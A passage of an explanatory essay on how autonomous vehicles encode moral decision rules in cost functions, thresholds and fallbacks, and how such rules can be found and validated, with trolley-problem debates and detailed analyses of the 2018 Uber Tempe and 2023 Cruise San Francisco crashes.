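# The dangers of unvalidated moral decision rules in autonomous vehicles and other high-stakes systems

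## What a moral decision rule is and what it means to validate one

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. On an ordinary trip, that software settles many small conflicts between people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, how long to hold up the traffic behind, and how hard to brake for someone who might step off the kerb. A moral decision rule is any instruction, threshold, weight or learned preference that a system uses to decide whose interests take priority. A hospital may also use one, such as a scoring formula, to rank patients for a scarce treatment, and military software may use one to mark people or buildings as possible targets. In each case, someone has to judge whether the rule is fit to use. Driving is the easiest example for explaining that judgment because most readers know the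 situations first-hand.

### How an AV drives

An AV repeats four steps many times a second: it perceives its surroundings, predicts how they will change, plans a path and follows it. Perception draws on radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), cameras and ultrasonic sensors. LaCroix (2022) explains in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the data typically pass through several neural networks. At a crosswalk, the system has to detect an object, recognise it as a pedestrian, predict whether the pedestrian will step into the road, and slow down or stop if so. An error at any step carries over into the next.

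Planning is the stage where different people's interests can conflict. The planner compares possible paths and speeds, commonly with a cost function, which is a formula that scores each possible action. The car takes the action with the lowest score. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a series of Google and Waymo patents in which the score adds up penalties for everything that might go wrong. Each penalty is the magnitude of the bad event multiplied by its probability. Risk has the same meaning here, probability times severity. The patents include the danger to pedestrians and other road users but do not specify who sets the magnitudes or how.

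When an AV comes up behind a cyclist, those magnitudes can affect who is delayed and who is put in danger. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, which was put to 18 experts. An AV taking a commuter to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines make it illegal to cross into the opposite lane, which is empty. If the AV waits, the commuter loses time. If it squeezes past within its own lane, it endangers the cyclist, who is a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or other person on the road without a vehicle body around them. If it crosses the lines to leave more room, some of the danger shifts to the commuter and anyone coming the other way.

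A planner might decide using penalties that its designers set. In an invented example, they assign 1,000,000 points to a collision with the cyclist, 2,000,000 to a head-on collision and 0.1 to each second of delay.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of a head-on collision | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | about 0 | 0 | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Pass close | 5 in a million | 0 | 0 | 5 |
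| Pass wide | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 0 | 2 |

The wide pass has the lowest score, so the AV takes it. If the penalty for delay is halved, staying behind scores 1.5 and the AV waits. If the delay penalty is restored but the penalty for hitting the cyclist is cut to 200,000 points, the close pass scores 1.0 and the wide pass 1.2, so the AV passes close. The formula has no penalty for crossing the double line; a two-point penalty would keep the AV behind the bicycle. Together, the penalties determine how much a cyclist's safety matters compared with a commuter's punctuality, even though nobody wrote that down.

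The 18 experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law, accepting that strict compliance can sometimes defeat the values behind it. Twelve of them were academics, and the researchers began recruiting through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of which considerations matter than of how widely people share them.

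A planner also needs a fallback for faults and crashes, which is to bring the AV to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The name can mislead, because a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is stable but still dangerous.

### Written, implied and learned rules

Some moral decision rules are written explicitly in the code or its settings. For example, an engineer may write that the car must leave at least 1.5 metres when it passes a bicycle. Another Google patent that Krügel and Uhl discuss describes an AV that moves away from a large truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. Anyone who reads that instruction can see that it shifts danger towards the small car.

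Other moral decision rules come from engineering choices that nobody made on moral grounds. Detection software assigns a confidence level to each object, and a team must choose the level at which the car brakes. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows and jolt its passengers, while a high one gives a smoother ride but endangers pedestrians whom the software recognises late. The choice is a moral decision rule even if the engineers discussed only comfort. An omission can also create such a rule. LaCroix notes that the software of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

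Other rules come from training data. Human drivers yield to pedestrians unevenly, and studies cited in *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) found discrimination by age, race and income. A network that learns to drive by copying people can pick up the same habit, and an inspector will not find it by reading the code, because no line contains it. One vehicle may well have rules of all these kinds, and they can conflict.

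### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system does what its specification says, while validation means checking that the specification is right for its purpose and the people affected. Testers can verify the 1.5-metre rule by driving the car past a dummy bicycle a few hundred times, in rain and at dusk, and measuring the gap. Validating it means determining whether 1.5 metres is enough at 80 kilometres an hour, whether the car should keep to it when that means following a bicycle slowly for ten minutes, and whether cyclists had any say in a distance that affects how much danger they face. Verification alone can't show that the rule is adequate, because a car whose specification requires only half a metre passes by leaving half a metre every time.

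A moral decision rule is hard to validate when it rests on a contested verdict, an answer to a moral question on which informed and reasonable people still disagree. Machine-learning engineers normally test a model against a benchmark, which LaCroix defines as a dataset plus a metric. They can score a model that sorts photographs because each photograph has a correct label, but philosophers design moral dilemmas so that no answer is clearly right. Researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks therefore need a substitute for the correct label. They usually choose public opinion, especially the answers to the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about unavoidable crashes. The score then measures how closely a system matches the average respondent. LaCroix calls this practice a category mistake and fears that it will become an industry standard, under which a company could present a vehicle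 as ethical based on a poll.

LaCroix concedes that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established one moral theory as correct. He also concedes that for someone who believes there are no moral facts, social acceptance may be the nearest thing to them. In that case, researchers should at least say that they are measuring acceptance.

The argument is strong against dilemmas but weaker against moral testing in general, because many moral questions about driving are not contested. Hardly anyone would defend a car that brakes later for poorer pedestrians, so a tester can check for that pattern and fail the rule if it appears. Where the verdict is contested, a validator has to judge the rule by the reasons its developers can give for it, how they chose it, and its effects on each group that bears the risk.

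A rule can fail validation because it is miscalibrated or misapplied. A miscalibrated rule has a defensible form but the wrong numbers. For example, it is defensible for a rule to weigh delay against danger, since a car that accepted no danger could never drive, but the rule might give delay ten times too much weight. A misapplied rule is used in a situation, or on facts, for which it was not made. A passing distance that engineers tuned for city streets may be far too small on a fast country road, and a sound rule for cyclists does not protect a cyclist whom the perception software has labelled as a signpost. Better numbers fix miscalibration, but fixing misapplication requires limits on where the rule operates, or better perception.

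### The trolley problem and the dispute over its relevance

Much of the writing on AV ethics starts from two imaginary cases, which Nyholm and Smids (2016) retell in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. A runaway trolley is heading for five people stuck on the track. In the switch case, a bystander can send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a very heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject the push, though both kill one person to save five. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference since Philippa Foot began the discussion in 1967. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the problem of explaining that difference, but in writing about AVs the phrase usually means any story in which a car must hit one person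 or another.

Nyholm and Smids describe a heavy truck that veers into the path of an AV with five passengers. A collision will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. They argue that this case only superficially resembles the switch case of the trolley problem. The bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, knowing only a few facts, whereas manufacturers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and citizens plan an AV's behaviour in advance and may consider anything they think relevant. The trolley problem also leaves out responsibility. After a real crash, people want to know who is to blame, and there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

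The difference that matters most for planning software is certainty. The bystander in a trolley case knows exactly who will die, while the AV has only estimates of the truck's weight and speed and the road's grip. The truck driver may brake half a second before impact, or the pedestrian may jump clear. Trolley cases don't test how people judge such risks. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to swerve into a pedestrian if the swerve were sure to kill him might accept it if the chance of killing him were 1 percent.

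Himmelreich also doubts trolley cases on engineering grounds. They require both a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose whom to hit, and these conditions are hard to meet together. If the car's systems have failed, it has probably lost the control it would need. If they work and the car is moving slowly, it can choose, but driving into a wall may only injure its passenger, so the choice is no longer between one life and another. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has no room left to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a worry, not a proof. He does not make the more common complaint that such cases are rare, since rare cases happen over enough miles. His other main objection is political. People disagree deeply about dilemmas, and a society needs a fair way to settle on a rule despite the disagreement, which no individual's answer to a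 trolley case can provide.

Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues from vehicle dynamics that a car should respond to all these supposed dilemmas with its best emergency stop. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues from moral premises for a similar policy that a car should not swerve around a person or vehicle if doing so puts others at risk. Lawlor holds that this follows from how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road, even if the bystander in the trolley problem ought to divert the trolley.

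The fullest defence of trolley cases comes from Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Keeling grants for the sake of argument that no AV will ever face a trolley case, but argues that these cases are useful because they isolate the features that make an act right or wrong. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which engineers can still use to understand how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, even though no gas is ideal. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that lack of realism is no objection by itself, and that a critic must say which difference between the imagined case and real driving blocks the inference from one to the other.

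Keeling uses one such case to test the claim that avoiding harm is the only thing that matters in driving. In this case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an AV could either brake and let the crash happen or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving many. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling finds it implausible that the car is morally required to do this, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it must also matter.

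Keeling handles uncertainty with the standard theory of rational choice. The car should take the action with the largest sum Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ), where cr(ωᵢ) is its degree of belief that the world is in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. (A cost function is the same idea with the sign reversed.) He uses trolley cases to help determine u, the theory of what is valuable, and adds probabilities afterwards. Himmelreich had pointed out that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, while engineers increasingly rely on learned behaviour. Keeling accepts that this rules out giving trolley cases to a crash algorithm as instructions, and defends them only as a guide to what designers should care about.

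Keeling's answer on uncertainty is only partly convincing, because it assumes that value and probability can be cleanly separated. Krügel and Uhl challenge this assumption with a choice between a one-in-two chance that one person dies and a one-in-three chance that two people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 for the first and about 0.67 for the second, so Keeling's formula, with each death counting equally, ranks the first as better. Someone who most wants everybody to survive would choose the second, which leaves a two-in-three chance of no deaths. Cases with certain outcomes can't settle which attitude is right, or whether imposing a 1 percent chance of death is one-hundredth as wrong as killing, as multiplying value by probability implies.

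Trolley cases still have a limited but real use. They can refute a specification, such as one that tells a car only to minimise total harm, but they cannot supply the correct answers for testing software. Keeling and LaCroix agree on this last point, although they start from opposite sides. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) takes a milder position than in 2016, arguing that the comparison with trolley cases always helps, either directly or because spelling out the differences shows what matters on real roads.

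### Risk in ordinary traffic

In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall objected, in Himmelreich's summary, that trolley cases offer only two options, assume certainty about the surroundings and the outcomes, and rarely occur. Goodall proposed treating AV ethics as risk management instead. Himmelreich takes up this proposal and extends it beyond safety, for example to the balance between safety and traffic flow, or to the noise and emissions that a driving style produces.

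Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of their 2024 paper, describes everyday driving as a "continuous trolley problem". Wherever a car positions itself in its lane, it gives somebody more room and somebody else less. This is still true when the car brakes, because it remains on the road at some distance from everyone else. An emergency stop may well be the right response in the last second before a crash, but a car also needs a rule for ordinary maneuvers such as passing a bicycle.

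In one study, German participants used a slider with 99 steps to position a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and entered the study. On average, they moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. The shift was modest, at about two steps for each unit by which the ratio of passengers rose. Participants chose much the same positions when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. This was not a misunderstanding, since 99 of 108 people in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for that car. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports that the great majority of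 almost 11,000 participants in eight countries also did not simply minimise the probability of a crash.

Some of the German participants had a cyclist on one side and a car on the other. With one person on each side, they gave the cyclist slightly more room than the car, but the difference was too small to rule out chance with much confidence (p = 0.088). As the number of people in the car increased, they moved closer to the cyclist. It would be a mistake to set a real passing distance from these results, because every collision in the study killed everyone involved, while a real close pass is dangerous to a cyclist and nearly harmless to the people in the car. The participants also only had to move a slider, which is easier than riding in a car that takes a risk on a stranger's behalf.

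The case for examining ordinary driving depends more on scale than on surveys. A person who passes cyclists too closely endangers the cyclists on one commute, but the same habit in software becomes what Himmelreich calls "a general policy" for every car that runs the program. Commercial pressure can shape that policy without anyone intending harm. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its liability steady has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

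### What "catastrophic" covers

A wrong rule can be catastrophic through a single grave event, such as a car driving at speed into a crowd. It can also do great damage that adds up from amounts too small to notice. In the invented example above, a fleet that made ten million passes a year would hit about 50 cyclists if it always passed close, but would hit about ten and have about five head-on collisions if it always passed wide. Each car would be working as specified, and an investigator who examined the crashes one at a time might never find the cause. The third way is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share the same fault. For example, a software update with a bad threshold can put the same error into thousands of cars overnight.

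## Finding the moral rules already in the software

Nobody can validate a rule without first finding it. In 2018, Uber's self-driving division had a list of core values describing its philosophy. It had also designed its cars' motion planner with a rule against braking in the first second of an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described both in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Anyone reading the list of values would have been very unlikely to discover the braking rule.

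### An audit in five steps

Someone looking for such rules can work through a vehicle's design in this order:

1. List the thresholds, defaults and fallbacks. A threshold is a number at which the car's behaviour changes. A default is what the software assumes when it lacks information, and a fallback is what the car does when it can't go on driving normally.
2. Ask of each entry who gains from it and who bears the risk. It helps to imagine the number doubled or halved and see who would complain.
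3. Ask who counts as a person to the system, and how the car treats someone who fits none of its categories.
4. Ask what the car does after an impact.
5. Ask whom the design relies on to step in, how that person learns of the danger, and how many seconds they have.

The probability at which a car is set to brake implies a judgment about how much worse it is to hit a person than to brake for nothing. Suppose that braking for nothing does harm F, that failing to brake for a real person does harm H, and that p is the probability that a person is there. Braking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F. A team that sets the car to brake at probability p* is therefore acting as if H/F were (1 − p*)/p*. For example, a threshold of 20 percent implies that hitting a person is only four times as bad as a needless stop, while a threshold of 1 percent implies that it is 99 times as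 bad. The ratio is only a guide, since a detector's confidence score may not be a true probability, but a team that would be embarrassed to defend its ratio has reason to reconsider the threshold.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that, besides magnitude and probability, some risk analyses consider how uncertain the probability is. An auditor should pay particular attention to what a car does when that uncertainty is high.

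The audit depends on internal documents, which outsiders rarely see before a system fails. The crashes in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023 are unusually instructive because investigators obtained the design rules as well as the recordings.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her.

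The software had four labels for what it detected: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It usually assigned a goal based on the label. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could extrapolate a crossing path for someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

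The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
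| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no past movement, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The car slowed early on to make a right turn, not because of her.

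Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block, and operator training used motorised dummies to simulate this. The company relied largely on the operator to protect people whose behaviour the software did not anticipate.

The emergency rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking above 7 m/s², about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up or eases off) above 5 m/s³. Unless the operator took over, the software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained and the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.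 If the permitted braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Uber said it had introduced the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. That was a reasonable worry. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the figures don't show how many followed needless braking. The evidence from Zoox, another robotaxi company, is clearer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, concluded in its *ODI Resume* (2025) on Zoox that hard braking by the company's cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox accepted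 that its software may have braked unnecessarily hard. A rule that makes a car quicker to brake is therefore not necessarily kinder, because it moves some of the danger to whoever is behind.

The rule against braking hard just to soften a crash is much harder to defend. It applied only after the software had checked the hazard for a second and calculated that it could not prevent the impact within its limits. The car would therefore brake hard only for people it could avoid hitting entirely. This gave the operator and the traffic behind a little more comfort and safety, but it meant a harder impact for the person in front.

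The design relied on the operator to make up for all of this. The software did not alert her when the pause began, and its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Whatever blame she deserves, an auditor has to ask whether a company could count on someone in her position. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, and it had moved from two people in each car to one.

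Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### What the braking rules cost

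A rough calculation illustrates how much the limits mattered once the software had recognised the emergency. It does not reconstruct the crash, since it assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the pedestrian stays at the point where the car hit her.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph).

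The jerk limit would have prevented this, because it lets braking build up from zero by only 5 m/s² each second. The car would have reached her after about 1.2 seconds, before it got to full permitted braking, and hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 24 mph |
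| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops after about 21 metres |

Uber adopted the 20 m/s³ limit after the crash. The last row uses Tempe police's calculation of the braking the car could achieve on that stretch of road. This leaves a margin of only about a metre, which a tenth of a second's delay in the brakes would use up, so the car might not have stopped in time. An impact at 18 mph would still have been serious, but it would have had only about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, in which Herzberg might have moved half a metre further.

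Changing any one of the rules would have achieved little. Without the one-second pause, the alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and it would not have braked hard. If Uber had kept the pause but allowed braking to soften a crash, the car would have started braking with less than four metres left and hit Herzberg at about 37 mph, even with no jerk limit. An auditor who tested the rules separately could have concluded that none of them mattered much.

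After the crash, Uber changed these rules together. It phased out the pause, allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of an impact, raised the jerk limit, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is some evidence that the earlier rules were less useful than Uber supposed, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms may be rarer and less dangerous than at 45 mph.

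### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless cars in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes and made the analysis public in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version has many deletions, including much of the section on how the car chose its response to a collision. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) worked from the same filing and was far more critical of the design.

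The two accounts differ most over the seconds before the impact. Exponent found that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. The car sent its command at 0.25 seconds and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. (The alert in the Uber car gave its driver at most a tenth of that time.) Koopman objects that developers who promise superhuman reactions should not use human reactions as the standard when a computer is slow.

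He also points out that the car had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking across its own lane, because its prediction model showed her out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but accelerating towards someone leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens. When she stopped in front of the Nissan, the paths the car predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that possibility when it planned the car's movement. It checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way. The software tracked the woman accurately, but asking who counts as a person would have revealed before the crash that its plans took danger to a pedestrian into account only if the car itself was going to be involved.

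The car's response after the impact depended on how severe Cruise's software estimated the collision to be. The estimate was based on several factors, including the type of object and the side of the car it had touched. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is. For a collision classified as a less severe side impact, the response was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic.

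Just before the collision, the woman was low on the ground and hidden from the car's lidar except for one raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, and chose to pull over. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact, and only because one wheel was no longer rotating in step with the others and the software registered a fault.

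The car opened a connection to Cruise's remote assistance centre, and staff there were watching and listening within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Staff could have instructed it to stay where it was, but it was not designed to wait for them.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, largely because of what the company had failed to tell regulators. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the corrected software.

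### The minimal risk condition as a moral rule

The pull-over was Cruise's way of reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation that defines the term, expressly leaves safety outside its scope. Arizona nonetheless made it a legal requirement in March 2018, when its governor ordered companies running cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. The order gives a complete stop as an example.

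Stopping is often right, for example when a car's sensor is failing. But Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this approach assumes the surroundings will adapt to a stationary car, and they collect incidents in which the surroundings could not. In Austin in 2026, an AV reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved it by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. The incidents come mostly from news reports and public hearings, so they show what can happen but not how often, or whether human drivers would have done better. They also show that a car that stops in the wrong place can put at risk people who have no say in the decision, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance,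 while the people in the car are usually safe.

Some engineers now argue that stopping needs its own risk assessment. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers cars that have stopped in a motorway lane because the software rated every other option as riskier. Someone working remotely may then have to judge whether rejoining traffic would be more dangerous than staying. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) would not call a manoeuvre "minimal risk" if the car halts without analysing its surroundings.

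Cruise's cars had graded fallbacks. A car with a tolerated fault in a safety system could finish its trip under stricter limits. With a more serious fault it pulled over, and if it lost its main driving functions entirely it stopped in its lane. Each fallback weighs the interests of the passenger, the traffic behind and people near the car. Letting a car finish its trip with a known fault, for example, spares the passenger an interruption but exposes everyone along the route to a somewhat less reliable car. That may be a sensible trade, but it needs the same scrutiny as a rule about whom to hit.

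After a collision, moving the car becomes more dangerous because someone may be lying next to it or under it. Cruise told regulators that its post-collision manoeuvre was meant to "minimize safety risks and other disruption", but did not explain how it weighed safety against disruption. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers towards clearing the road quickly. If so, complaints about cars blocking the road in a minimal risk condition helped to create the more serious risk of a car moving with someone under it.

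A rough calculation can help check whether disruption deserved that much weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that waiting for a remote worker to look at the scene delays 20 people by two minutes each, or 40 person-minutes, and that a severe injury is as bad as a million person-minutes of delay. That is nearly two years, and probably too low. Moving off without a check would then be justified only if the chance of severely injuring someone was below 40 in a million, or 1 in 25,000. After a collision with something that is not a vehicle, it is hard to believe the chance is that small. The calculation leaves out the danger of another vehicle hitting the stopped car, and a blocked ambulance would change the result a great deal. A stop on a motorway might well give a different result from one on a city street with a 25 mph limit.

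Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote assistance is worth the disruption. This seems right for the streets where Cruise operated. When emergency services reached the woman, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was until they had freed her.

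### The objection that perception failed

An engineer could fairly object that neither crash was about moral rules. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, Cruise's failed to locate one, and the remedy for both is better perception. Exponent partly supports this reading, because it identified the root cause of the dragging as the software's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact.

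One way to test the objection is to imagine each crash twice, first with only the perception improved and then with only the rules changed.

| | Better perception, same rules | Same perception, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | With her path predicted 2.6 seconds before impact, the car has about 48 metres to stop and needs about 42 | Hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact cuts the speed from 39 mph to roughly 18 to 24 mph |
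| San Francisco | The software registers a frontal impact and the car stays where it is | The car waits for a remote worker, who sees that it has hit someone |

The Tempe figures are estimates made in the same way as the earlier ones, with Uber's original braking limits in the left-hand column. They strongly support the objection in this case, since better prediction would probably have prevented the crash, while better emergency rules would have made it less violent. Uber's own simulation also supports the objection. In it, Uber's later software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time, although that software had new rules as well as better perception.

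In San Francisco, either change would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. A correct map would probably have prevented it too, since the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach. Exponent called the mistaken side-impact classification the root cause, but it was one of several things that had to go wrong together. That choice is natural for a firm hired to find technical faults, and Exponent placed Cruise's wider safety systems outside the scope of its work.

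Some of what looks like perception is a rule for acting under doubt. The Uber and Cruise cars each met an object that their software could not classify consistently. Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the way. Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user when it chose a response to a collision. Exponent concluded that, because of this default, losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect what the car did after the impact. Cruise had no similarly cautious default for doubt about where the woman was. The software used the last position it had for her, although its tracking had been intermittent, and the car moved.

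*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) similarly argues that the car in Tempe had no robust strategy for deciding what to do while its information was inaccurate. The paper describes a disagreement among sensors, whereas in the NTSB's timeline the problem was mostly that the label drawn from one sensor, the lidar, kept changing. The criticism applies equally to both accounts. Sensors will keep making mistakes, so someone has to choose what the car does when they happen.

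Neither car malfunctioned in the usual sense. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip and responded to the emergency as its designers had specified, so its emergency rules could have passed verification. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Uber's jerk limit is best described as miscalibrated, since some limit on sudden braking is defensible and Uber later quadrupled it. Cruise's pull-over rule was misapplied, because moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, but the car did it with a person underneath.

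The question remains even with better perception. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had ceased business. That May, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right next to it, and that the company had corrected this in all 270 vehicles. Zoox also described a separate system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff, but did not state whether the car has to wait for their answer before driving on.

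## Taking the rule from a moral theory, an ethics commission or a law

An auditor who has found a moral decision rule still needs a standard to judge it against. Moral philosophy, government ethics commissions and the law all offer standards, and each has some authority that a software team lacks. They are easier to compare using a single case. A car with three people in it stalls across the lane in front of an empty AV, which cannot stop in time. If the AV brakes and stays in its lane, it injures all three. If it swerves, it misses them but injures one bystander on the pavement. All four injuries would be equally serious.

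### Three moral theories and one case

Under harm minimisation the AV should swerve, because one injury is better than three. The theory suits software, since a cost function already adds up harms, but it can make people victims for perverse reasons. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, a harm minimiser hits the one with the helmet, who will be hurt less. Defenders can reply that a rule which discourages helmets does more harm in the long run, so a consistent minimiser would reject it. That works in principle, but designers would then have to predict how people will change their behaviour in response to the software, and a planner's score for a single manoeuvre doesn't include such predictions.

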